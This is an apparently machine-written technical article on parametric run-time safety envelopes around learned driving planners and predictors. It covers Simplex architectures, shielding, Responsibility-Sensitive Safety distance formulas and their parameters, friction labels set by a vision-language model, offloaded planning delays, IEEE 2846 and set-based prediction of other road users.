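# Parametric safety envelopes around learned driving models: measuring and limiting rule violations at run time

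## Learned driving models and the idea of a run-time envelope

An automated car turns sensor measurements into a path many times a second, and in most current designs a trained neural network does much of this work. A parametric safety envelope is a layer of explicit rules around such a network. While the car drives, the layer computes which states or commands the rules allow, compares the network's output with them, and raises an alarm or intervenes if the output is outside the allowed range. "Parametric" refers to the numbers in the rules, such as a response time or a braking rate, which engineers can choose, check and change without retraining the network. The term covers a family of designs developed in several fields, and no standard defines what an envelope must contain.

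### What the models take in and put out

A learned predictor is a trained model that forecasts how other road users will move. It uses the recent positions and speeds of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians, usually with a map of the lanes, to predict their likely positions over the next few seconds, often as several alternatives, each with a probability. A learned planner outputs the path or commands for the automated car itself, called the ego vehicle.

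Many planners are now "end-to-end". In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the term for systems in which training optimises the whole mapping from inputs to driving. The inputs may include camera images, lidar, radar, the car's own speed, maps and route commands. The outputs range from steering and throttle values to full trajectories. A program can check a trajectory for collisions, drivable area and comfort before the car follows it. A steering command is much harder to check because its effect depends on the vehicle's state and the controller. Research has mostly moved to trajectories, which makes envelopes easier to apply.

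A learned driving model can work from few inputs. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes an open planner with 68 million trained weights. It receives the front-camera image, another from one second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, target points 40, 60 and 80 m ahead on the route. It learned by imitating about 1,800 hours of human driving. KE:SAI also describes the "copycat" problem, which has affected such planners from the start. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a planner can predict most of the future speed by assuming the current speed will continue. A planner that learns this shortcut brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. To prevent this, KE:SAI withholds the speed input until the network has learned to interpret the camera images.

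Larger driving models also take in and produce language. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model with about 2 billion weights. It takes multi-camera video, the car's recent motion and navigation text, and produces a trajectory, adding written reasoning only when the situation requires it. Computing a trajectory from the camera images takes 160 to 190 milliseconds on NVIDIA's in-car computer, during which a car moving at 20 m/s travels 3.2 to 3.8 m.

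According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing networks that go from raw sensor data to steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, a vice president at the robotaxi company Waymo, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale. Waymo has an interest in saying so, since a high bar favours the company with the longest record. Its own system is also closer to end-to-end than his argument suggests. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a single model, trainable end to end, that both predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectories. In planning, much of the disagreement is about what should surround the network.

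### Why testing runs out

The easiest test to run is replay. The planner receives a recorded drive, and a program measures how far the planner's path departs from the human driver's. The recorded traffic does not respond to the planner. In closed-loop simulation, the simulator moves the ego vehicle, lets the other vehicles react, and gives the planner the new situation. Guan and colleagues also describe an intermediate test, which scores a plan for collisions and progress while the surrounding traffic keeps to its recorded movements.

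A car follows another, both at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its learned planner proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s². After two seconds, the planned position is 2 m ahead of a human driver who held speed. In replay, this is a small error. In a closed loop, the car is now 2 m/s faster than the one ahead and closing the gap, and its cameras record views that are rare in careful human driving. The planner is outside the situations it learned from, which is called distribution shift, and each further mistake can take it further from them.

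Closed-loop testing catches such failures, but it is much less useful for events that nobody thought to simulate, and road mileage is a slow way to find them. If a failure occurs at random, once in N miles on average, the chance of driving N miles without it is about 37%, and bringing that chance down to 5% takes roughly 3N miles. A fleet therefore needs some 300 million failure-free miles before its operator can be 95% confident that the failure is rarer than once in 100 million miles. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports a total below that, and Waymo retrained its models along the way, so no single version of the software drove all of those miles. Waymo concedes that nobody can find every edge case on the road.

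It is unclear how to determine whether a collection of scenarios is large enough, as Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI*. They cite a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that required a white truck, a brightly lit sky, and a particular truck height and angle, all at once.

Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, describes a more recent case. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026, after its cars had driven into construction zones. It filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and a day later another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, effective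 11 November. Waymo told Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, that there were no injuries or collisions on US 101. Still, a very experienced developer had tried to fix a known fault, and it came back within months.

### One pass through the wrapper

If engineers cannot establish in advance that every output will be safe, they can still check each output at run time. Rueß and Burton define the safety envelope as a set S of states that are known to be safe. S is meant to be an under-approximation, so it may omit some safe states but should contain no unsafe ones. They also require that emergency braking, EB, end in a state in S whenever it starts in one, which they write as $EB(S) \subseteq S$.

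Return to the two cars at 20 m/s, and put 45 m between them. As a stand-in for a real rule, require a gap of at least two seconds of travel at the ego vehicle's speed. (Actual systems use more careful formulas, of which Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is the best known.)

The wrapper first observes: two speeds and a gap. It then computes the envelope, which at 20 m/s means any gap of 40 m or more. The margin is the difference, +5 m, so the car is inside. Next comes prediction. If the planner gets its 1 m/s² and the car ahead holds its speed, the gap after t seconds is $45 - t^2/2$ and the required gap is $2(20 + t)$, which leaves a margin of

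$$m(t) = 5 - 2t - \tfrac{1}{2}t^2.$$

The margin falls to zero after about 1.7 seconds and to −5.5 m after 3 seconds. If the car ahead brakes gently, at 2 m/s², the margin reaches zero after about 1.3 seconds. The plan starts within the rule but breaks it shortly afterwards, so checking only the present state is not enough.

The wrapper could then accept a plan that stays inside the envelope. It could correct this one, since any constant acceleration up to about 0.48 m/s² keeps the margin from going negative for three seconds if the car ahead holds its speed. Or it could discard the plan and switch to a fallback, such as a simpler planner or manoeuvre that holds the distance or brakes. The car carries out the result for a fraction of a second, and the loop starts again with fresh measurements.

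When the corrected three-second plan ends, the margin is zero and the ego vehicle is still 1.4 m/s faster than the car ahead. It stays inside the envelope only if it immediately brakes at 0.7 m/s² or more. This is easy on a dry road, but the wrapper has to check that it is possible. If the wrapper checks only the plan itself, it can approve a path that ends in a state with no allowed command.

### Measuring, warning, preventing

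The loop contains three jobs that people often treat as one. The first is measuring, which assigns a number to a violation, such as how far the car was outside the rule, for how long, or with what probability. The margin in metres is one such number, and formal languages for traffic rules generalise it to a quantity called robustness. Measurement can happen long after the drive, when it can no longer change what the car did. For example, Waymo's Critic system searches driving logs for undesirable behaviour.

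Warning means announcing a violation before it occurs, here by perhaps 1.7 seconds. A run-time monitor, a program that evaluates the rules while the car drives, can do this even if it cannot control the steering or brakes. Its alarm is useful only if a driver or a fallback system has time to act on it.

Preventing a violation requires the authority to change the car's commands. A safety filter replaces an unsafe command with an allowed one before the car executes it. In principle, it needs only a yes-or-no test, not a graded measure of how bad the command was. Good performance at one of these jobs is weak evidence of good performance at the others. For example, a monitor may rank dangerous situations very well and still raise its alarm too late for the car to brake in time.

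A wrapper's role also depends on which model it surrounds. A wrapper around a predictor can widen the forecast by an error bound, reject positions that no vehicle could physically reach, or replace the forecast with a worst-case assumption, but it affects the car's motion only through the planner that uses the result. A wrapper around a planner acts on the motion directly, but it needs a forecast to check the plan against. If one network supplies both the forecast and the plan, both can be wrong for the same reason. For example, a network that fails to detect the brake lights ahead will forecast a steady speed for the car in front and plan to accelerate, and a check that relies on that forecast will pass the plan.

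### From Simplex to shields to cars

The idea is older than learned driving. Lui Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001) describes, according to Crenshaw (2008), an architecture that switches between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem. Sha explains the principle of this architecture, called Simplex, with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast one run but allow it only to rearrange items, then check its output, which takes far less work than sorting. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The combination therefore always sorts correctly, regardless of how the fast program works.

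Control is harder because there is often no quick way to check whether a command is correct. Sha instead proposes a weaker check of whether the state after the command would still lie within the stability margin, the region where the simple controller can keep the system stable. The system rejects the command if the state might fall outside this region, and otherwise accepts it without knowing whether it is correct. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose complex normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region that a secondary controller, derived from the older 747, can handle.

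Later work relaxed parts of the scheme. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module can also hand control back once the system is safe and stable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that requires extensive verification of the backup and the switching logic, and another that requires no assumptions about the backup's safety. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove that run-time checks can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks occasionally issue unsafe commands.

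Shielding brought a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) place a shield either before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces only unsafe actions. They compute the shield in advance by solving a game between the system and its environment, in which the system must avoid every state from which the environment can force a violation. Their example is a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. The corrected plan above raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The method works without knowledge of the learner's inner workings but needs a model of the environment. This model may be coarse but must cover everything the real environment can do, which is hard to ensure in open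 traffic.

*Follow the STARs* (2025), a later shielding paper, describes shields as treating existing policies as black boxes, using only their inputs and outputs. The usual pattern in road vehicles is closer to Simplex. Rueß and Burton describe a monitor, built with traditional methods, that controls the switch between an AI channel and a conventional safe channel. In NVIDIA's driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end network does the core driving while a classical safety stack runs in parallel as a guardrail. Nikkei Business's *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit Seminar Review* (2026) reports that, at a September 2026 industry event, NVIDIA described an arbitration layer that compares the trajectories from a classical stack and a reasoning stack in real time and selects one.

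In Waymo's version, a separate onboard layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo departs from the pattern by also using the network's intermediate results, such as detected objects and elements of the road layout, for safety validation during the drive. The wrapper therefore does not treat the network strictly as a black box. The intermediate results give it more information for its checks, but it also inherits the network's perceptual errors wherever it has no independent source. For example, a traffic-law check will not stop a car at a closed lane if every input to the check shows the lane as open.

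Waymo's design also departs from Sha's argument, which depends on the component that makes the final decision being simple enough to verify. Waymo describes its validation layer as itself "AI-based", with techniques from reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. A learned checker may well catch more than a simple one, but it needs its own assurance argument.

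## The safe-distance rule and its parameters

The two-second rule gives a gap of 40 m at 20 m/s, whether the car ahead is moving or stationary. A car that reacts after one second and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs 70 m to stop from that speed, so it would hit a stationary car 40 m ahead. A better rule has to include both cars' speeds and braking. RSS, developed by three researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, does this.

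*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases five driving rules on the duty of care in tort law, which requires reasonable care from anyone whose actions could harm others. The rules are: do not hit the car ahead, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The rules concern only the car's motion, so they apply to any planner, learned or not.

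### Deriving the distance

Suppose a rear car with speed $v_r$ follows a front car with speed $v_f$ in the same lane. The gap between them is safe if the rear car avoids a collision even in the following case. The front car suddenly brakes at up to $b_{max}$ until it stops. The rear car accelerates at up to $a$ during its response time $\rho$, then brakes at $b_{min}$ or harder until it stops.

During the response time the rear car covers at most $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$, and its speed rises to $v_r + \rho a$. Stopping from that speed takes a further $(v_r + \rho a)^2/(2b_{min})$. The front car travels $v_f^2/(2b_{max})$ before it stops. The gap has to cover the difference:

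$$d = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{max}}\right).$$

$b_{min}$ is the weakest braking the rear car may use in its response, and $b_{max}$ is the strongest braking the front car is expected to use.

The formula uses only the two stopping points, although the cars could touch earlier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rule this out by assuming that $b_{min}$ is smaller than $b_{max}$. With this assumption, once the two speeds are equal, the front car is slower until both have stopped, so the gap only shrinks. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

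*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) points out that the assumption fails when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², with $\rho$ = 1 s and $a$ = 2 m/s². The original formula gives a safe distance of 1.25 m. But the rear car closes in by 3 m during the response time and by another 4.5 m before the speeds match, so any initial gap under 7.5 m ends in a collision. For such cases, Koopman and colleagues require a gap at least as large as the distance lost before the speeds match.

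RSS also improves on the two-second rule by allowing for a bad command during the response time, as long as the command does not exceed $a$, and for a full stop afterwards. If the gap is safe now, the ego vehicle can still avoid a collision by braking. The three-second plan that ended with the margin at zero and the ego vehicle still closing in needed a separate check for this.

### When the rule applies and what it demands

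Cars in neighbouring lanes often drive side by side, with no lengthwise gap, so RSS also sets a minimum lateral distance. In the bad case, both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways until neither is drifting. A small margin must still remain between them, because no car holds its line perfectly. With a response time of 0.6 s and lateral acceleration and braking of 1.5 m/s², two cars driving exactly parallel need 1.08 m plus that margin.

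A situation counts as dangerous only if both distances are too short. The proper response depends on which of them became too short last. If the cars were one behind the other and the gap shrank, the rear car has to act. During the response time it may do anything except accelerate harder than $a$. After that it must brake at $b_{min}$ or more until the gap is safe again, and if it has stopped, it must not set off. The front car must brake no harder than $b_{max}$. If the cars were side by side and one drifted over, the drifting car must stop its sideways movement. When the other driver does not respond properly, the ego vehicle must also swerve or brake out of danger if it can do so without endangering anyone else. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there are no collisions if every car behaves this way and the assumptions hold.

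The ego vehicle can consider its neighbours one at a time, which matters for a program that runs many times a second. Each neighbour sets an upper limit on acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies all of them. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up for one behind it. If it did, a tailgater and a braking car ahead could call for contradictory responses. Such contradictions do arise where routes cross or merge, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add definitions based on priority for those cases.

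### How much depends on one number

Let both cars drive at 20 m/s again, with $\rho$ = 1 s, $a$ = 2 m/s² and $b_{max}$ = 8 m/s². With $b_{min}$ = 4 m/s², the required distance is

$$20 + 1 + \frac{22^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 56.5 \text{ m}.$$

Changing only $b_{min}$ gives the following values. The last column is the number of cars that could pass a point in one lane if every car were 5 m long and kept exactly the required gap.

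| $b_{min}$ | Required gap | Gap in travel time | Cars per hour and lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 76.7 m | 3.8 s | about 880 |
| 4 m/s² | 56.5 m | 2.8 s | about 1,170 |
| 6 m/s² | 36.3 m | 1.8 s | about 1,740 |

In the same traffic situation, the two cars 45 m apart are 8.7 m inside the envelope if $b_{min}$ is 6 m/s² and 11.5 m outside it if $b_{min}$ is 4 m/s². The more cautious value, 4 m/s², cuts lane capacity by about a third and leaves gaps that other drivers will fill. An envelope with 6 m/s² fits ordinary traffic, but the car must be able to brake that hard whenever it needs to.

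After the response time, the rule requires the following car to brake at $b_{min}$ or harder. A car that follows at 36.3 m, the shortest gap in the table, must therefore brake at 6 m/s² or more each time the gap becomes too short. IEEE (2022) cites a UN regulation on automated lane keeping that counts any braking demand above 5.0 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, so this gap is suitable only for a car designed to respond with emergency braking.

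The other parameters matter less at this speed. With $b_{min}$ at 4 m/s², each extra tenth of a second of response time adds about 3.3 m. Harder braking by the front car can raise the required gap from 56.5 m to at most 81.5 m, the value if it stopped instantly. The gap grows without limit as the ego vehicle's braking weakens, reaching 238 m at 1 m/s².

### Why fixed values fail

The core objection by Koopman and colleagues is that a car's braking ability is not constant. Friction depends on the tyres as well as the road. On a downhill slope, the tyres press less firmly on the road and gravity pulls the car forward. In a bend, cornering uses some of the grip available for braking. Brakes overheat, get wet and wear out, and the car ahead may have better brakes or tyres than its maker fitted. Two cars can also have different grip on the same stretch of road, for example when the leader brakes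 on a cleared wheel track in snow and the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice.

For two cars at 25 m/s and a response time of half a second, the calculated safe gap is 40.5 m if the ego vehicle can count on braking at 0.6 g (5.9 m/s²) and the car ahead brakes at up to 1 g. On ice, where the ego vehicle can brake at only 0.05 g, the gap is 695 m. Across all the tabulated combinations, the gap ranges from 1.4 m to 727 m, so no single value is both safe in winter and tolerable in summer.

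Intel, Mobileye's owner at the time, paid for this work and employed one of its three authors, so the criticism came from people who wanted RSS to succeed.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a worst-case value for $b_{max}$, because a car designed for infinitely strong braking ahead would have to treat every car in front of it as stationary. Weast (2020), the Intel co-author of the 2019 paper, makes the same point in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, using a race car as an example. He argues that if the strongest brakes in the world set the following distance, the automated car will be safe but nobody will want to ride in it. He prefers "reasonable and foreseeable" assumptions, tuned to local driving culture.

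At the speed in the case above, near-worst-case assumptions about other cars' brakes are practical. Allowing for a race car ahead that brakes at 50 m/s², roughly the limit for Formula One, raises the gap from 56.5 m to 77.5 m. That is inconvenient, but ice under the ego vehicle's own wheels raises the gap much more. German rules for automated vehicles, which IEEE also cites, let the developer assume that cars ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which adds 5 m to the gap compared with 8 m/s². The same caution about the ego vehicle's own brakes and the road produces the gaps of several hundred metres, and even worst-case assumptions about them may not be enough. Koopman and colleagues describe an icy valley in which the car ahead slides down, up the far side and then backwards into the follower.

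### Fitting the values to people

Developers can also choose values that reproduce how people drive. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) does this for German motorways, with $\rho$ = 0.6 s, $a$ = 5, $b_{min}$ = 6 and $b_{max}$ = 8 m/s². The value of $b_{min}$ is based on a German rule of thumb, "half the speedometer", which gives a distance of 50 m at 100 km/h, close to the formula's result of about 48 m. *Naturalistic Driving Behavior*, a project of the Arizona institute IAM, aims to derive parameter values from existing recordings of everyday driving.

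Recorded driving includes drivers' bad habits. According to *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022), drivers in American traffic data fell short of a three-second distance rule by around 10% on average. A model fitted to such data treats the shortfall as normal. A more fundamental problem is that the two most important parameters, $b_{max}$ and $b_{min}$, describe hard stops, which are rare in everyday recordings, so most of the data provide little information about them.

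Models of a competent driver do not determine the parameter values either. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) takes a reference driver from the UN lane-keeping regulation. That driver brakes at 6 m/s² after a response time of 0.35 s. With that response time, the 36.3 m gap in the table shrinks to 17.8 m, less than one second of travel. Intel's open-source RSS library lists default values, but Intel's *Parameter Discussion* describes them as suggestions that anyone may change.

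### Adapting the values while driving

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions in which a car may operate into many small regions, which they call micro-ODDs (operational design domains). One region might be a flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph, another a hill with patches of ice. Each region has its own bounds on the parameters, and engineers can prove the safe distance for the worst case within those bounds. It remains uncertain whether the car has selected the right region.

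The car can use prior knowledge as well as measurements to select a region. Near freezing, it should switch to a region that allows for ice before it reaches a bridge, even if its sensors haven't detected any. It might occasionally test its brakes lightly to check that they still perform as expected. Koopman and colleagues left the hard part, the mathematics of the switching, to future work. If the car selects "dry" while it is on ice, a proof for dry roads does not apply.

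A learned model can also estimate the values directly. The traffic predictor *SafeCast* (2025) infers acceleration and braking limits from the recent paths of surrounding road users to avoid excessive caution. But a few seconds of gentle braking do not show how hard a car can brake, so an estimate of $b_{max}$ based on them will tend to be too low, which makes the required gap too short.

### A vision-language model as the source of the parameters

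*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents something close to a micro-ODD selector. A vision-language model labels the front-camera image by road surface (dry, wet or snow), weather, time of day and street lighting. A fixed table converts the surface label into a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2. The other three labels give a visibility score between 0 and 1.

These two numbers set the envelope. The ego vehicle's assumed braking becomes $\mu g$, up to the mechanical limit of the brakes. In the running example, with the car ahead still braking at 8 m/s², the required gap is about 27 m on a dry road, 58 m on a wet one and 119 m on snow. Poor visibility adds a further margin that grows with speed. Yang and colleagues also limit braking and steering jointly,

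$$\sqrt{a_x^2 + a_y^2} \le \mu g,$$

where $a_x$ is the acceleration along the road and $a_y$ the sideways acceleration in a bend. RSS treats the two directions separately, so it can approve hard braking in a curve where the tyres have no grip left for it.

The language model runs every two seconds, while a conventional controller picks commands inside the envelope 20 times a second. Yang and colleagues tested the system in the driving simulator CARLA. In the hardest test, a car ahead braked to a stop in one of three conditions: dry daylight, a rainy night or snow. The adaptive system succeeded in all 54 runs. The same controller with its envelope fixed at dry-road values succeeded in 81.5% of runs, and a controller with no envelope in 51.9%. On snow, the fixed-envelope controller succeeded in 9 of 18 runs. With no car ahead, the fixed-envelope controller stayed in its lane in 6 of 18 snow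 runs. The adaptive system slowed to an average of 44 km/h and stayed in its lane in all 18.

When the fixed envelope failed, the car usually slid out of its lane because the controller braked and steered as if the road were dry. The car seldom stopped too late. So the joint limit on braking and steering probably contributed more than the longer following distance did. Part of the early slowing before bends comes from a cost term in the controller, outside the envelope, so a different controller might not slow down in time.

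Yang and colleagues also switched off one adaptation at a time. In snow, adapting friction alone was enough, while adapting visibility alone left the success rate at 50%. Their conclusion that both are necessary is less well supported in rain, where adapting friction alone succeeded in 17 of 18 runs and the full system in all 18. The fixed envelope used the most optimistic friction value, so the tests show that adapting is better than assuming a dry road. They did not compare adapting with a fixed, cautious value, which might have been just as safe, only slower.

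### What a learned model puts at risk

The formula is still exact, and engineers can inspect both it and every entry in the table. The language model can affect the formula only through a short list of labels, so it has much less influence than a network that chooses the distance itself. But the guarantee now depends on the labels being correct. If the model outputs "dry" on a snow-covered road, the envelope allows a 27 m gap where the car needs 119 m, and the controller will follow the envelope without correcting the error.

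Extra training on about 8,400 simulated images raised the share of test images in which the model got all four labels right from 42.5% to 98.3%. After this training, it got the road surface right in 99.4% of test images. At one output every two seconds, the remaining 0.6% means about ten wrong surface labels an hour. An isolated error might do little harm, but consecutive images of the same road look alike, so a mistake may well persist. The accuracy figure also counts all surface errors equally, although mistaking snow for a dry road removes the protection, while mistaking a dry road for snow makes the trip slower.

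The test images came from the same simulator as the training images, and Yang and colleagues matched the friction table to that simulator. On a real road, "snow" covers a wide range of grip, and there is no label for ice. If the true friction coefficient is 0.1 rather than 0.2, the car in the example needs about 243 m, twice the distance the rule sets when the road is correctly labeled "snow".

Timing is a further weakness. Because the model takes 1.2 seconds to process an image, the label in use can be more than three seconds old, and a car at 90 km/h travels about 80 m in that time. The camera looks ahead, which offsets some of the delay. When the label changes from "dry" to "snow", the required gap in the example immediately grows by more than 90 m. Yang and colleagues require the gap to be at least the safe distance, but no command can satisfy that condition just after such a jump. The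 car needs a defined way back into the envelope, which is the purpose of the proper response in RSS.

A more cautious design would start from the low-friction values and relax them only when independent evidence, such as air temperature or wheel behaviour, agrees with the camera. The learned model could then slow the car by mistake but could not loosen the envelope on its own.

### Delay as a parameter

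The response time $\rho$ is the time between an event on the road and the car's reaction, including the time the planner needs to compute a trajectory. It becomes less predictable if the trajectory is computed outside the car. In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) study a car that can hand its trajectory planning to a nearby server over a mobile network, which saves energy and onboard computing power.

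They measured both response times by making an object appear in front of a simulated car and timing the reaction, 500 times for each set-up. In 99% of the runs, the car reacted within 0.319 s using its own planner and within 0.450 s using the server. With $b_{min}$ at 4 m/s², the cars in the running example need a safe distance of 34.7 m with their own planner and 38.8 m with the server.

Dehler and colleagues added a third state, "guarded", between safe and dangerous. In this state, the gap is shorter than the safe distance for remote planning but still long enough for the car to switch to its own planner and then respond. In the example, this applies between 36.4 m and 38.8 m. The server continues to plan while the car starts its local planner at a low rate and loads the settings for the proper response. If the gap falls below this range, the local planner takes over. The preparation cut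 the average switching time from 96 to 54 milliseconds.

In eight drives on public roads in Ulm, the researchers added 0.3 s to both response times to provoke critical situations more easily. The guarded state passed without a switch seven times and preceded a dangerous state six times. The situation went straight from safe to dangerous four times, leaving no time to prepare.

The drawback is that the car uses the server less, especially at intersections. In simulation, the method shortened the time that the car spent in dangerous situations while the server was planning. RSS defines which situations count as dangerous, and the method exists to enforce that definition, so the result confirms that the switch works but doesn't show whether crashes become rarer.

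The 99% value is harder to defend. RSS treats $\rho$ as an upper limit, and a system that runs ten times a second would exceed the 99% value about once every ten seconds. Dehler and colleagues argue that the next cycle, a tenth of a second later, will very likely be on time. That holds if delays are independent, but a congested network tends to produce several late messages in a row, and response times measured in advance cannot reflect the state of the network at that moment. Dehler and colleagues leave predicting network quality to future work.

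### What IEEE 2846 standardises

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the parameters, because the values determine what every driver may assume about every other. The standard IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions about other road users that a developer's safety model has to consider in a set of common situations, but it leaves the bounds as symbols without numerical values. When the ego vehicle follows another, for example, the developer must assume some upper bound on the leader's braking. For a car behind the ego vehicle, the list includes its greatest acceleration, its weakest braking and its response time. These correspond closely to the quantities in the RSS formula, but the standard does not prescribe RSS.

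The bounds must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE defines as behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence, a definition that leaves much to judgement. In the working group's review of published measurements, pedestrians cross at 1.5 to 1.9 m/s on average, but the highest recorded speed for someone running across an intersection is 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of a world-class sprinter. A car that allows for someone running out at that speed from behind every parked van will have to drive very slowly in the city.

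The IEEE working group's web page, *WG*, states that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. This is a large exclusion for a wrapper around a learned model, because the speeds and gaps in the formula come from perception.

The April 2022 edition of IEEE 2846 is still current. IEEE (2022) lists it as active, together with an amendment, 2846a-2025, that adds lane changes and more types of road user. In a May status report, IEEE (2026) said that the approved draft of the amendment was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer. The group's eight voting companies include Waymo, NVIDIA and Zoox, but not Mobileye or Intel.

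A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing and validating parameter values but again does not fix them. One developer may assume that cars ahead brake at no more than 6 m/s², and another 10 m/s². Both can follow the standard if they justify their figures, though at 20 m/s their required gaps will differ by 13 m.

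## Bounding what other road users may do

RSS needs only a few numbers about the car ahead, mainly how hard it may brake. But a car in the next lane can also swerve, and a car at a junction can turn or wait. Suppose a learned predictor assigns a 90% probability to a neighbouring car staying in its lane and 10% to it moving over. Even if these probabilities are correct, a planner that keeps clear of only the most likely path will plan for the wrong path 10% of the time.

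A wrapper can ignore the forecast and compute everywhere the other car could go, and it can narrow that region using limits learned from human drivers. Alternatively, it can keep the forecast and add a margin based on the forecast's past errors.

### Every position the rules allow

A vehicle's reachable set contains all positions and speeds it could reach within a given time under stated limits. Koschi and Althoff, in *SPOT* (2017), present an open-source tool that computes the area such a set covers on the road. It starts with a circle. If a vehicle can accelerate in any direction at up to $a_{max}$, then after $t$ seconds it must be within

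$$r(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}a_{max}t^2$$

of the point it would have reached at constant velocity. With 8 m/s², roughly the grip of a good dry road, the radius is 4 m after one second, 16 m after two and 36 m after three.

Most of that circle is irrelevant in ordinary traffic, so SPOT computes a second region from the road map, assuming that vehicles follow lanes in the direction of traffic, do not reverse and exceed the speed limit by at most 20%. It also assumes that their acceleration falls at higher speeds, because engine power is limited. Both regions are deliberately too large, so that each contains every motion its assumptions permit. Their overlap therefore contains every motion permitted by both sets of assumptions. SPOT then subtracts from the overlap the space around the ego vehicle that others may not legally cut into.

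Rueß and Burton's set of safe states has to err on the small side, but a set of positions that other road users may occupy has to err on the large side. If the ego vehicle's planned path never touches this second set, the vehicle will not cause a collision within the forecast period, provided the assumptions hold.

Because the sets grow quickly, Koschi and Althoff recommend using them only for short periods. An ordinary forecast, which can come from a learned predictor, guides the longer plan. The wrapper checks the first part of that plan against the sets. If the check fails, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory that passed an earlier check.

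### When a driver breaks a rule

The sets are small enough to be useful mainly because they are based on assumptions that people obey traffic rules. SPOT therefore checks these assumptions at every update. If a road user violates one, SPOT removes it for that road user only.

The successor, *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020), removes the lane rule in stages. In the strictest setting, the prediction assumes a car stays in its lane. If the car changes lanes, the prediction covers all lanes in the same direction. This is the default starting point, since lane changes are usually legal. If the car enters an oncoming lane, the prediction covers every lane, and if it leaves all lanes, the road no longer limits the prediction. Numerical limits rise when a car exceeds them, to the measured value plus a small allowance,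 so a driver who brakes at 9 m/s² gets a new limit of 9.5 m/s².

Suppose a car 4.8 m long keeps to the right-hand lane at 20 m/s on a road with two 3.5 m lanes in each direction and a limit of 100 km/h. With the default values, the car would travel 24 m in two seconds under full braking and 45 m under full acceleration, since the engine rule limits acceleration to 2.8 m/s² at 20 m/s. Including the car's length, the prediction covers 26 m of one lane, about 90 m².

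| Assumption that still holds | Area covered after 2 s |
|---|---|
| Stays in its own lane | about 90 m² |
| Stays in lanes of its own direction | about 180 m² |
| Stays in some lane | about 350 m² |
| None about lanes | more than 800 m² |

An ego vehicle coming the other way can ignore the car as long as one of the first two assumptions holds. Once the car has crossed the centre line, the prediction also covers the ego vehicle's lane, and the ego vehicle has to plan around a blocked stretch. The last step is so large because the method computes the limits on speed, engine power and reversing along lanes, and can apply only the circle when there is no lane.

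The 2020 version also allows for road users that the car cannot see. It places phantom vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians at the edges of the car's field of view, and gives the moving ones every speed the rules permit.

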